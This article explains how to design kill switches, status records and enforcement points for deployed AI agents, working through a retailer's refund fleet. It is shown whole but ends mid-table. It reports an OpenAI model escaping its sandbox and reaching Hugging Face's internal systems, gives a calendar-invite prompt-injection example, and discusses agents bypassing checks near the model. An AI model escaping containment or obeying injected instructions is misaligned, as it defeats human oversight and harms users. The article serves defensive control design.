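# Kill switches and operational-status controls for deployed AI systems

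## What a kill switch and an operational status are

A kill switch for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a control that forces the system to stop quickly, without its cooperation and outside its normal shutdown procedure. An operational status is a recorded value, such as active, suspended or retired, that shows whether a deployment of the system may run and in what mode. In an emergency, the kill switch changes this status, and separate components called enforcement points then block the system's actions.

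The term comes from machinery, where a kill switch or emergency stop halts a dangerous motion. US lawmakers have since applied it to AI. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Under their bill, companies that run the largest AI systems would have to keep a technical means of halting them. According to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, the bill came two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had bypassed its sandbox (a closed test environment), reached the open internet and gained access to machine-learning company Hugging Face's internal systems.

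### Models, agents and the people who run them

A model is a trained program that takes in text or other data and produces output. The output changes little until a person reads it or other software acts on it. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it use tools, such as a database search, an email account or a payments interface. That software passes the model's output to the tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle until the task ends. An effect is a change that the agent causes in the outside world through these tools, such as a payment or a sent email. Whether a stop succeeds depends on these effects, because a payment that the model requested earlier may still go out after the model has stopped producing output.

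The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others. The operator, which EU law calls the "deployer", is the organisation that runs the system in its own work and is responsible for it. Both may have some means of stopping the system, which raises the question of who has the authority to do so. For office software with built-in AI, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer would use the kill switch.

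A retailer, for example, might run a fleet of customer-service agents that together issue one refund every two seconds. The average refund is €40, so the fleet pays out €20 a second, €1,200 a minute and €72,000 an hour. The retailer is the operator, and the company that supplies the model is the provider. When an agent decides that a customer should get money back, it sends a request to a separate payments service, which moves the money.

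Stop time is the time from the decision to stop the system until the last effect it can still cause. If refunds continue at the usual rate of one every two seconds, at about €40 each, a stop time of T seconds allows T/2 refunds worth about €20 × T after the decision to stop. That is 15 refunds, or €600, in 30 seconds and 300 refunds, or €12,000, in ten minutes. The loss can be smaller because some of those customers may be entitled to their refunds, but it would be larger if the fault also sped up the refunds.

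### How the status, the switch and the enforcement points fit together

A status record cannot stop a system by itself. If a manager at the retailer changes the fleet's entry from active to suspended in a database that no other software reads, refunds continue at €20 a second. The change takes effect only at an enforcement point, a component that reads the status and refuses requests or actions accordingly. The retailer could put one in a gateway between the agents and the payments service. Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommended such a gateway to IT Brew as a place to monitor agents' tool calls for odd behaviour, such as sudden spikes in call rates. It is also a good place to refuse those calls, provided that the agents have no other way to reach the payments service.

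In an emergency, an employee presses the switch, which writes "suspended" into the status record. The gateway reads the new value and rejects the next refund request. The payments service may still be processing requests that passed the gateway a moment earlier, and the stop time runs until the last of them has gone through or failed.

If the retailer's switch only terminates the programs that run the agents, it works quickly, but the agents may not stay stopped. Server-management software commonly restarts a program that has stopped, so that a crash doesn't take the service down. The restarted agents resume work unless the switch has also changed the fleet's status from active, in which case the gateway refuses their refunds.

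### The industrial emergency stop

Machine designers dealt with much of this long before AI agents existed. The European Union's machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, distinguishes an emergency stop from two routine ones. A normal stop brings the machine safely to a complete standstill and then cuts the energy to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that move it. An operational stop leaves the energy on, and the machine must then monitor and maintain the standstill. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. This is a reasonable test for software too. The retailer's red button adds very little if it halts refunds no sooner than the ordinary shutdown does.

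*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the international standard for emergency stops, sets more detailed requirements. A single human action must trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override everything else the machine does, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It must also be designed so that nobody has to weigh the consequences before using it. In the retailer's case, an employee who sees money going to the wrong people should not have to work out which transactions are half complete before stopping the system. The engineers need to have dealt with that in advance.

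ISO allows an emergency stop to supplement other safeguards but not to replace them. A stop button helps only after someone has noticed the danger and pressed the button, while a fence around a robot also protects people who haven't noticed anything. The retailer's closest equivalent to a fence is a limit on the size of each refund and on the total refunded per hour, which it needs however good its kill switch is.

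An emergency stop also latches, meaning that it stays in force after the person releases the button, until someone deliberately resets it. While the stop is in force, no start command may take effect on the operations it halted. Without a latch, the stop would end on release, and the next start command, perhaps from an automatic controller or a colleague who hadn't seen what happened, would restart the machine. Latching was not always a firm rule. The foreword to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), an earlier edition of the standard, lists manual reset and mechanical latching among its significant changes from the 1996 text.

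Resetting the button must not restart the machine either. Under the European Union's regulation, releasing the device may "only permit restarting". The person at the button may be able to judge that the emergency is over, but not whether the machine should run again. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes an accident that shows the danger of treating these as one decision, although it involved a sensor and no emergency button. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. The clean sensor sent the signal to resume, and the robot continued its programmed path and struck him.

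The retailer's fleet should therefore stay suspended after the emergency is cleared, until an authorised person separately sets it to active. This gives that person time to review the requests that built up during the stop. If customers' requests kept arriving at the usual rate, an hour's stop would leave 1,800 refunds worth €72,000 waiting, and an automatic restart could send them all before anyone had checked whether the fault was gone.

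The regulation also covers unplanned interruptions. When power or a network connection fails and returns, the machine must not start unexpectedly, and the failure must not prevent it from stopping if someone has already given the stop command. A server would break the software equivalent of this rule if it rebooted and reactivated agents that an employee had suspended.

### Three stop categories and their software counterparts

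IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the power. *Stop Categories*, a reference page from the robot manufacturer Universal Robots, describes three types: category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 stops the robot in a controlled manner and then removes power, and category 2 stops the robot but leaves the drives powered. The categories concern motors, so applying them to software is an analogy.

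**Category 0**, the most abrupt of these, cuts the power. This does not always stop a machine fastest, because, as Lenze's *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* points out, a rotating motor then coasts down unless something stops it mechanically. The software equivalent is to terminate every agent program and revoke its credentials (the keys or passwords that give it access) at once. The payments service will still process refunds it has already accepted. The sudden stop can also leave work unfinished, such as a refund that went out but that no agent recorded in the customer's file before being terminated.

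**Category 1** allows a little time for an orderly stop. The motor slows along a planned curve and loses power once it has stopped. The retailer's version would refuse new refunds immediately, allow ten seconds to record which requests had already gone out, and then terminate the programs and revoke the credentials. If the design let refunds continue during those ten seconds, about five more, worth €200 in total, would go out. The wind-down needs a fixed deadline, and software outside the agents has to run it, because a kill switch should work without a faulty agent's cooperation.

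**Category 2** resembles a pause. The motor keeps its power and control functions while the control system monitors the standstill. OSHA describes using such stops where people and robots share a space. Keeping the power on allows a quicker return to work and reduces wear on the hardware. Movement in the safeguarded space during the standstill triggers an immediate stop, much like an emergency stop. The robot may resume without anyone pressing a button once the system has confirmed that no workers remain in the space. A paused agent fleet would likewise keep its programs, open conversations and credentials while the gateway refused every refund. An attempted refund during the pause would be a good reason to move to category 0.

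Category 2 is not for emergencies. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger, and the ISO standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, depending on a risk assessment. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* lists all three categories under the same standard, which could mislead a reader into thinking category 2 is allowed too. The restriction exists for good reason, because while the power stays on, only the control system keeps the machine still, and the control system may be what has failed. Similarly, only the gateway holds back a paused agent whose credentials still work. A pause may be enough if the agent's replies are puzzling but harmless, but if money is going to fraudsters, the retailer should also revoke the credentials.

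A dead man's switch works the opposite way from a kill switch. The machine runs only while a person keeps holding a handle, pedal or button, and stops when the person lets go. Industrial robots have a version called an enabling device. OSHA explains that a worker inside the robot's space must hold the device in its centre position for the robot to move. A software version is the lease, a permission to run that expires unless something renews it.

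### How much a stop covers

Each emergency button in a factory has what ISO calls a span of control, the section of machinery it stops. The default span is the whole machine. Designers may choose narrower or wider spans, for example where stopping all linked machines would create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production, but they must make each span clear to the person at the button. AI systems need the same clarity, because "turn it off" can mean at least five different things.

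| Level of the stop | What halts | What may continue in the retailer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One conversation or task | The agent's other conversations and the rest of the fleet |
| Agent | One agent, in all its sessions | The other agents, which may take over its customers |
| Deployment | The operator's whole installation for one purpose, here the customer-service fleet | Refunds already with the payments service, and the retailer's other AI systems |
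| Model version | One release of a model, for every customer to whom the provider serves it | Agents that switch to another version |
| Provider's whole service | All the models that the provider serves, for all its customers | Agents that switch to another provider, and refunds already with the payments service |

A broader shutdown is not always more reliable. If the retailer's software switches to a second model whenever the first is unavailable, the refunds will continue even if the provider withdraws the first model version from every customer. Suspending the deployment at the payments gateway would stop the refunds without affecting the provider's other customers. IT Brew notes that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. Jason Rebholz, whose company Evoke Security works on making agents visible to the firms that run them, told IT Brew that a universal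 switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the whole internet. He has a commercial interest in local control, but the retailer's case gives his view some support, because the operator knows which actions are causing the harm and the provider may not.

A narrow stop works only if the operator can tell its agents apart. If every agent in the fleet shares one payments credential, the retailer cannot revoke it for one agent without cutting off all of them. In IT Brew, Brian Trzupek of the digital-security company DigiCert advised IT teams to inventory their agents and give each agent workload its own identity, whose access they can then limit or revoke. Sherlock would also keep that identity separate from that of the person who launched the agent. Otherwise, a stop either locks the employee out as well or leaves the agent working under the employee's name.

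The span must also include connected equipment. Under the European Union's regulation, where machines work together, the stop controls must be able to halt all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. In the retailer's case, the related equipment is the payments service. It need not shut down altogether, since other parts of the business may depend on it, but someone must be able to make it reject refunds from the suspended fleet.

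### Suspending and decommissioning

Suspending a system stops it reversibly and keeps its state and records. Decommissioning it ends its operation permanently and removes its access, credentials and dependencies. The two differ in what remains after the system stops, whereas the stop categories describe how it stops. For example, the retailer could stop its fleet as in category 0, terminating every program and revoking every credential. This would still be a suspension if the retailer kept the settings and conversation records and could issue new credentials later.

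In an emergency, suspension is usually the better first step because it is quick, it preserves evidence for investigators, and the retailer can undo it if the alarm was false. But if the suspended fleet's credentials still work, one mistaken edit to its status could start the refunds again. Another accident on OSHA's list involved a similar risk. A maintenance worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague tripped the power switch by mistake, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand. OSHA lists failure to lock the power off properly as one possible cause.

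Decommissioning removes that possibility, but it takes longer and requires more knowledge of the system. The retailer has to delete the fleet's payment credentials, cancel its scheduled jobs, close its accounts with other services and move any software that relied on the fleet to something else. It also has to keep any records that the law or an investigation requires.

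## Designing the status field and its permitted transitions

The status record needs separate values for suspension and decommissioning because they leave a deployment in different conditions. It also needs values for a fleet not yet approved and a fleet in normal operation. Designers usually define these values in a status enum, a fixed list that software can act on without interpretation. If the retailer's staff could type anything into the field, one might write "suspended", another "on hold" and a third "paused until Monday", and the gateway could not reliably determine which of these should block refunds.

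### Four status lists

Existing lists of statuses differ widely, mainly because they serve different purposes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on controlling what agents may do, recommends four states for an agent's identity. JamJet's *lifecycle.rs*, a source file from a software library for agents, defines five. The European Commission's current text of *Annex VIII* to the EU AI Act lists what providers must enter in an EU database about high-risk AI systems. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells federal agencies how to fill in a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

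| Condition | Surapani and colleagues | JamJet | EU register (European Commission) | US inventory (OMB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet in use | registered | Registered: does not accept tasks yet | none | pre-deployment: in development or acquisition |
| Limited trial | none | none | none | pilot |
| In use | active | Active: accepts and carries out tasks | on the market, or in service | deployed |
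| Temporarily stopped | suspended | Paused: takes no new tasks, but existing ones continue | none | none |
| Winding down for good | none | Deactivated: finishes existing tasks, then becomes Archived | none | none |
| Ended | retired | Archived: the record remains for reference | no longer placed on the market/in service | retired: development or use has ended since the previous inventory |
| Recalled by the provider | none | none | recalled | none |

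JamJet's Paused state could mislead someone in an emergency. If an agent is halfway through a task of 100 refunds, pausing it still lets the remaining 50 go out, worth €2,000 at the retailer's average refund. None of the library's five states means "stop the existing tasks as well".

Neither official list has a value for a temporary stop. According to FedScoop, US agencies reported about 3,600 AI use cases for 2025, and each had to fit one of the four values. An agency could suspend a system in February, restart it in October and report it as deployed in December. OMB encourages agencies to update their public inventories during the year, but even an up-to-date entry could not show the suspension in its status field. That is tolerable in a public inventory of the AI the government uses, but it would make the field useless for a gateway that has to check whether a system is suspended.

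The EU register has a similar gap because its status field describes the provider's product. Providers must keep the status up to date, but the part of the annex that deployers fill in has no status field. If the retailer's fleet counted as high-risk and the retailer suspended it, the provider's entry would still correctly read "on the market, or in service". The European Union's amendments of July 2026 kept the status field in the form for systems that a provider considers not to be high-risk, but removed two other items. Under the same amendments, the rules on classifying systems as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 for most systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

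The annex's wording would also need tidying before software could use it, because a program needs a defined set of values. The wording ends with "no longer placed on the market/in service, recalled", and the comma leaves it unclear whether "recalled" is a separate value.

Surapani and colleagues give a practical reason for having both "suspended" and "retired". If the only options are "exists" and "deleted", people tend to withdraw an agent's authority by deleting the agent, along with its records. Keeping a retired agent's entry lets the retailer show which agent issued a disputed refund. The survey is a literature review, so no experiment supports this design advice.

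### Three facts in one field

A status field often has to cover three separate facts: a system's lifecycle stage, its permissions, and its health. The retailer's fleet, for example, might be in a pilot with a few hundred customers, have permission to issue refunds today, and have crashed ten minutes ago.

On most days, one word is enough to record a system's lifecycle stage, whether it has permission to run, and whether it is running, because a deployed system normally has permission and is running. Compliance staff can use that word to report the stage, and engineers can use it to check whether the service is up. The three facts stop matching mostly when something goes wrong, which is also when people need the field most.

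Collibra's *About Lifecycle management* describes a governance product in which the status of an AI system's entry is its lifecycle stage, once a customer turns the feature on. The default stages for an AI use case are Ideation, Development and Monitoring, followed by Rejected or Archived. "Monitoring" doesn't show whether the system is currently allowed to run. OMB treats a use case as operational if an agency has it "actively authorized or utilized", so a system that is authorized but idle gets the same value as one in use without authorization.

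Merging the facts can cause two kinds of accident at the retailer. In the first, an employee changes the fleet's status from "pilot" to "suspended". The record no longer shows that the fleet was in a pilot, so whoever restarts it may set it to "active" and open it to every customer. In the second, a monitoring program writes "down" when the agents crash and "active" when they recover. If an employee suspends the fleet while the agents are down, the program lifts the suspension when they recover.

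A single status field would need 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 values to cover every combination of four stages, two permissions and three conditions of health (working, failing and unknown). Three separate fields are simpler, provided that the operational status field holds only the permission. "Pilot" belongs in another field, but "registered" and "retired" can stay, because the first means that the fleet may not run yet and the second means that it may never run again.

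### Why the status belongs to a deployment

OpenAI is due to remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026 for people who sign in through a subscription plan. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* explains that developers can still use the model through the API, the interface through which other companies' software sends it requests. In August, OpenAI's list of API retirements, *Deprecations*, showed no shutdown date for GPT-5.5. The list gives GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement for customised versions of GPT-4 that shut down on 23 October, nine days after GPT-5.5 leaves ChatGPT.

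A status attached to the model would therefore have to read "retired" and "active" at the same time. A model can also be retired from the API first. OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025, but The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* (2026) gives 27 June 2026 as the date of its removal from ChatGPT. Retirement dates can also differ between customers of the same product. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Enterprise customers kept GPT-5 models until 19 February 2026, six days after the general retirement date.

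Providers' terms also cause some confusion. At OpenAI, a "deprecated" model still works but has a shutdown date, and a "legacy" model works but no longer receives updates. Only "shut down", or its synonym "sunset", means customers can no longer reach the model, though in some cases a developer may keep using it by arranging dedicated capacity.

The retailer should give each deployment its own record and include the model version as one of the details. If its fleet reaches GPT-5.5 through the API, the change on 14 October does not affect refunds. But if the gateway looked up permissions by model, an employee who read the news and marked GPT-5.5 as retired would accidentally stop the refund fleet and any other system that used the model. Suspending the refund fleet on purpose would also stop those other systems.

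The model version still matters to the approval. Surapani and colleagues would withdraw an agent's authority after events such as a change of model or prompt, leaked credentials, or abnormal patterns of tool calls. If the retailer replaces GPT-5.5 with another model, it should therefore suspend the fleet and approve it again. Surapani and colleagues also warn that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to payments without any change to its own code. They would require a new approval, or narrower permissions, whenever an agent gains a tool or a tool's definition changes.

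### Desired and observed status

The desired status is the status an authorised person has chosen. The observed status is the status each component last reported, with the time of the report. The retailer needs to store both because a decision to stop and an actual stop are different events.

Suppose the gateway runs as three copies that share the traffic equally, and an employee suspends the fleet at 14:00. Two copies report within seconds that they have read the new value. The third has reported nothing since 13:58. If it is still using the old value, it is letting through a third of the refunds, about €400 a minute. A screen with one field would show "suspended", and the employee might start writing the incident report. A screen with both fields could show "suspended, confirmed by two of three gateways", and the employee would know to revoke the fleet's payment credentials.

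An early version of a project called AI Agent Assembly illustrates the danger. Its gateway tracks the individual operations that agents carry out, and a dashboard lets staff pause or terminate them. The project's *In-Flight Ops Registry* explains that the developers first built the pause, resume and terminate commands as placeholders. Each returned the standard web code for "accepted" and wrote a line in a log, so that the developers could connect the dashboard's menus before the real functions existed. Anyone relying on that reply would have thought an operation had stopped when nothing had happened to it. In the later design, the dashboard treats a pause as provisional until the server confirms it.

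Keeping the desired and observed status in separate fields also allows each to have its own write permissions. Only authorised people can change the desired status, and only the components can change the observed status, so a monitoring program that detects the agents running again cannot lift a suspension. The observed field also needs an "unknown" value, because a component that has stopped reporting may have stopped working or only lost its connection.

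Comparing the two fields shows what kind of problem the retailer has. If the desired status is active but the agents are not running, there is an outage, and customers wait for their money. If the desired status is suspended but refunds are still going out, the stop has failed, and someone should act at once.

Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a similar division for agent systems in general. One part of their architecture decides what should happen and under whose authority, another runs the approved work and reports back, and each is responsible for its own records. Their paper is a draft proposal without measurements, but the idea has long been used in server management. They cite Kubernetes, widely used software that continually compares what is running with what engineers have declared should be running and corrects any difference. Software of this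 kind restarts agents after a switch has only terminated their programs.

### A transition table for the refund fleet

The retailer must also decide which status changes to allow. The table below uses the survey's four states and adds "draining", in which agents take no new requests but finish those they have begun. Draining suits planned maintenance and roughly matches JamJet's Paused. The service manager runs the fleet day to day, and the risk officer works in a different part of the business.

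| Change | Who may make it | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| New record → registered | Service manager | A named owner, a list of the fleet's tools and its refund limits |
| Registered → active | Service manager and risk officer together | Test results, including a trial stop |
| Active → draining | Service manager | A note of the planned work |
| Registered, active, draining or suspended → suspended | Any one person on the list of those who may stop the fleet, or an automatic monitor | None beforehand; a reason afterwards |
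| Suspended → active | Service manager and risk officer together | The cause and its correction, and a review of the refunds that are waiting |
| Registered or suspended → retired | Service manager and risk officer together | Confirmation that no refund is unsettled, and a list of records to keep |

The five states give 25 possible "from" and "to" pairs, counting a state paired with itself. The table permits nine of them, and the software refuses the rest. Only two of the permitted transitions lead to "active", and both require two people and evidence. A draining fleet must become "suspended" before it can return to "active", so that every restart goes through the same check. Software can make the change to "suspended" when the last task ends.

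Every state except "retired" can change to "suspended", including "suspended" itself. Two employees may notice the same fraud and press the switch a few seconds apart, and the second should not get an error message that makes them doubt whether the fleet has stopped. AI Agent Assembly lets staff terminate a single operation from any unfinished state, and repeating the command does no harm. JamJet's check permits only six changes, which do not include pausing an agent that is already paused. Staff also cannot pause an agent that is still registered, for instance to block an activation that looks premature.

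"Retired" is the only final state. People sometimes change their minds about retiring a system. OpenAI deprecated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, restored it after some subscribers asked for more time, and then announced its retirement again, for February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). A retailer that wants its old fleet back should create a new record with a new identifier and have the two managers approve it. If the retailer reactivated the old record instead, an old credential or a forgotten scheduled job that names the former fleet could start working again.

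A comparable OMB rule requires agencies to report a retired use case once, after which they may omit it but must never reuse its identifier. The previous year's instructions, OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), barred agencies from removing retired use cases at all. The stricter rule suits the retailer better, since a customer or an auditor may ask about a refund several years later.

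### One person to stop, two to restart

A false alarm only delays refunds, which the retailer can pay later. If the alarm is real, spending ten minutes finding a second person to approve the stop could permanently lose the retailer €12,000. Waiting for a second approver before a restart delays the refunds a little longer, but a hasty restart could release the whole backlog with the fault still present.

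A second required signature also makes a stop less certain. Suppose two managers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of answering within ten minutes. If either can stop the fleet alone, the chance that at least one answers in time is 99 per cent (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), but if both must agree, the chance that both answer in time is 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). This fits the ISO requirement that a single human action trigger an emergency stop.

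Having two people review a restart makes it less likely that a remaining fault is missed. If each reviewer overlooks a fault one time in ten, and they judge independently, both overlook it one time in a hundred. Reviewers are rarely that independent, particularly if both read the same incident summary, so the risk officer should look at the payment records directly before approving.

The retailer needs two separate permissions, one to stop the fleet and one to approve a restart. Collibra shows the button that changes an asset's stage only to users with permission to update its status, but the same button moves the asset forwards or back. That is fine for tracking paperwork, but in a kill switch anyone trusted to stop the fleet could also restart it, and the retailer would probably respond by giving fewer people permission to stop it.

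One person could misuse the power to stop the system, or use it too readily, but the record shows who stopped it and the two managers can reverse the stop. The reasoning is weaker for a system that is dangerous to stop, such as one that routes emergency calls. Its operator would need a substitute ready before letting many people stop it.

### Late and conflicting changes

An old instruction can arrive late and still request a permitted change. The usual remedy is to give the record a version number that increases by one with each change. A request to activate the fleet must include the version that the approvers saw, and the database accepts the request only if that version is still current.

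Suppose the fleet is suspended at version 41. At 14:00 the two managers approve a restart, and their software sends "activate, if the version is still 41". The database makes the change and moves to version 42, but the network loses the confirmation, so the software prepares to send the request again. At 14:03 an employee sees money going to fraudsters and suspends the fleet, which creates version 43. The repeated request arrives at 14:04 still specifying version 41, so the database rejects it.

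Without the version number, the late request would look valid, because it carries two genuine approvals and "suspended to active" is a permitted change. The check in JamJet's file would accept an equivalent request, because it compares only the current state with the requested one. The fleet would resume paying out €20 a second while the employee still believed it had stopped.

The database has to compare the version and write the new status in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a suspension could arrive between the comparison and the write, and the activation would overwrite it. A single database must also set the order of all changes, because two copies that both accepted changes could each create a version 42, one active and one suspended.

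A request to suspend should take effect whatever the record's current version is, and should increase the version number. If it too had to name the current version, a harmless change to the record a second earlier could cause the database to refuse an emergency stop.

Pressing the switch should raise the version number even if the fleet is already suspended. For example, managers might investigate one fault and approve a restart from version 43, while another employee discovers a second fault and presses the switch. If the press changed nothing, the restart would go ahead despite the new alarm. If it creates version 44, the database rejects the restart and the managers have to look again. AI Agent Assembly can return the existing record when someone repeats a terminate command, because no operation leaves the terminated state.

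Comparing timestamps is less reliable than comparing versions. If the system kept the update with the latest timestamp, an activation from a server whose clock ran ten seconds fast could override a suspension that an employee ordered a few seconds later.

The record and its version number must also survive a server restart. AI Agent Assembly's registry exists only in memory, so restarting the gateway empties it. The design leaves permanent storage for later, which may be acceptable for operations that last seconds. In the retailer's fleet, however, a restart would erase a suspension. If version numbers then restarted at 1, an old activation request might match the current version by chance.

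### The case for a plain on/off flag

An engineer might object that all of this creates opportunities for error, and that a simple on/off flag would be safer. The objection has some merit, because every component can interpret such a flag, nobody under pressure has to choose between "draining" and "suspended", and there are no obscure combinations to test. A gateway that doesn't recognize "draining" might treat it as permission to continue.

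The engineer is right about the gateway, which needs a yes or a no for each refund. The retailer can derive that answer from the fuller record. JamJet does this for new tasks with a one-line function that returns "yes" for Active and "no" for everything else. The retailer's rule could be nearly as short. It would allow a refund if the fleet is active, or if it is draining and the agent had already begun the task. Any value that the gateway doesn't recognise would then block the refund. Employees don't need to see the full list of statuses in an emergency, because the red button can always write "suspended".

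The record behind the gateway needs more than an on/off flag. "Off" would describe an untested fleet, one that an employee stopped five minutes ago and one that the retailer retired last year, and the same edit would switch on any of them. Even if the flag carried a version number and required two approvals, the software could not tell which evidence to require. Teams usually respond by adding flags such as "approved", "draining" and "archived". Four flags have sixteen combinations, and someone has to decide how the gateway should treat a fleet marked on, draining and archived at once.

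Some systems need only an on/off flag. If an agent just drafts text for one team, has no tools and appears in no official register, stopping it at the wrong moment loses a few minutes' work, and restarting it by mistake does little more harm.

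## How a status change becomes a refused action

At 14:00:00 an employee at the retailer presses the switch, and the database records the refund fleet as suspended. But the agents are still answering customers, the scheduler is still starting jobs, and the payments service still accepts the agents' credentials. Refunds continue until the new status reaches an enforcement point.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, distinguishes these enforcement points from the policy decision point, the service that decides whether to allow a request. This lets one team manage the rules centrally while many gateways apply them. The decision is simple for a suspended fleet, because every refund must be refused. It is harder to get that decision to every enforcement point and ensure that no request can bypass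 them all.

### Six places to refuse an action

| Enforcement point | What it blocks | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Model-serving gateway, which passes the agents' requests to the model | New requests to the model | Tool calls that the model has already requested, and agents that switch to a model elsewhere |
| Feature flag, a setting that turns part of an application on or off | New chats, if the flag controls the chat window | Open chats, and any program that reads the flag only when it starts |
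| Task scheduler, which starts jobs from a queue or at set times | Jobs that have not begun | Jobs that have begun, and refunds from live chats |
| Tool gateway, which passes the agents' requests to the payments service | Every refund request that reaches it | Conversations with customers, and refunds that take another route |
| Credential issuer, which gives the agents short-lived access tokens | New tokens and renewals | Existing tokens, until they expire |
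| Network rule, which cuts the agents' servers off from the payments service | New connections between the two | Agents on other servers, and sometimes connections that are already open |

Cutting off the model acts furthest from the payment. If the model has just produced a list of twenty refunds, the agent's software can send all twenty without contacting the model again. A feature flag that hides the chat window is quick to change, but it doesn't stop a customer who opened the window at 13:59. A network rule works even if the tool gateway is faulty, but it blocks everything on the connection, including lookups of past payments if the agents make them there. Some firewalls check only new connections, so an engineer has to close the old ones separately.

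Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put these controls. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but agents can bypass it more easily. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass, but often receives little more than the caller's credential. In their example, a calendar invitation contains an instruction for an assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. The email service receives a valid credential and an outside address, just as it would if the user had wanted to send the message.

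Stopping a fleet requires much less context than that. The payments service only has to recognise that a refund comes from the suspended fleet, which it can do if the fleet has its own credential. The retailer should therefore place its main stop as close as it can to the point where refunds are paid. Surapani and colleagues also rule out relying on the prompt. An instruction to stop issuing refunds is not an enforcement point, because the model may not follow it.

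Refunds can continue if even one route bypasses the retailer's enforcement points. Complete mediation means that every effect passes through an enforcement point. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a way to achieve this for agents that manage cloud servers. The agents can propose changes but have no credentials to carry them out. The cloud platform rejects changes from the agents' own accounts and accepts them only from authorised identities, such as a broker program that first checks that each proposal has been approved. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a payments service that accepts the fleet's refunds only from the tool gateway.

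### Push, polling and cached status

A gateway that polls reads the status record at fixed intervals and uses a stored copy, called a cache, in between. If the retailer's gateway polls every 30 seconds and the suspension comes just after a reading, refunds continue for almost 30 seconds, which allows up to 15 refunds, or €600. The average delay is half the interval, or 15 seconds. Measurements of the *Sovereign Execution Broker* prototype fit this pattern. It polled every five seconds and, after a revocation, took 2.6 seconds on average and 5.2 seconds at most to start rejecting all requests.

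If three copies of the gateway poll at unrelated moments, the slowest takes 22.5 seconds on average to read the change, three-quarters of the interval. The average loss is still €300, because each copy handles only a third of the refunds. Delays add up when one cache feeds another. If the gateway polled a regional copy of the status record that was refreshed every 30 seconds, a suspension could take a minute to arrive.

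*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that avoids this delay by checking the kill switch at every authorisation, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action. The check has to be fast because it slows every request. In the broker prototype, a typical check took 0.03 milliseconds with a cached value and 2.4 milliseconds when the broker fetched the value over a private network. That difference could matter at thousands of requests a second, but the retailer issues one refund every two seconds, so its gateway can read the record each time.

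With push, the status service sends each change to the gateways immediately. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol that carries security events, including revocations, between systems in near real time. A gateway that relies on push alone keeps the old status indefinitely if it misses the message, whereas a polling gateway picks up the change at its next poll. The retailer can use push for speed and polling as a backstop. It should still base its worst case on the polling interval, because the push message may fail.

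### Access tokens that outlast the stop

An access token is a credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when. In a common design, the issuer signs the token, and the payments service checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. The check is quick and works even when the issuer is offline.

It also means the payments service cannot find out that someone has revoked the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls revocation in such a design "extremely hard or even impossible". The paper's remedy is a validation service that the receiver contacts before accepting a token. This adds a network delay to each transaction, which the paper describes as acceptable in most cases.

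Under *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' actions before they run, a revocation takes effect only when the component checking the credential observes it. The revocation does not undo actions that finished earlier. If the service that issues revocations is down, nobody can revoke a credential.

When the retailer suspends the fleet, the credential issuer can refuse new tokens at once, but existing tokens work until they expire. The broker prototype requested 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, but the minimum lifetime for credentials from Amazon's cloud service was 900 seconds. The broker could therefore stop approving changes within about five seconds while a credential it had already obtained stayed valid for up to 15 minutes. The design reduces this risk by limiting what each credential permits and by using Amazon's credentials in a proxy that checks each request.

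### Calculating the stop time

Stop time, T, has three parts:

T = W + max(D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ) + R

W is the time needed to write the new status. Each D is the delay on one path to the outside world, from the write until some component on that path starts refusing actions. R, the in-flight remainder, is the time that actions already past the last check need to finish or fail. The formula uses the largest D because the paths close in parallel, and effects can continue until the slowest path has closed.

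A path may contain several checks, and it closes as soon as any one of them refuses. Suppose a refund through the gateway needs both the gateway's permission and a valid token. If the gateway polls every 30 seconds, that path closes within 30 seconds, even if the token lasts 15 minutes. But if agents can also send the token straight to the payments service, the direct path stays open until the token expires.

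The table excludes write time and in-flight work. It applies when the issuer refuses new tokens as soon as the status changes and refunds continue at the usual rate.

| Arrangement | Slowest path | Refunds after the stop, at most | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway polls every 30 seconds; payments service accepts 15-minute tokens directly | 900 seconds | 450 | €18,000 |
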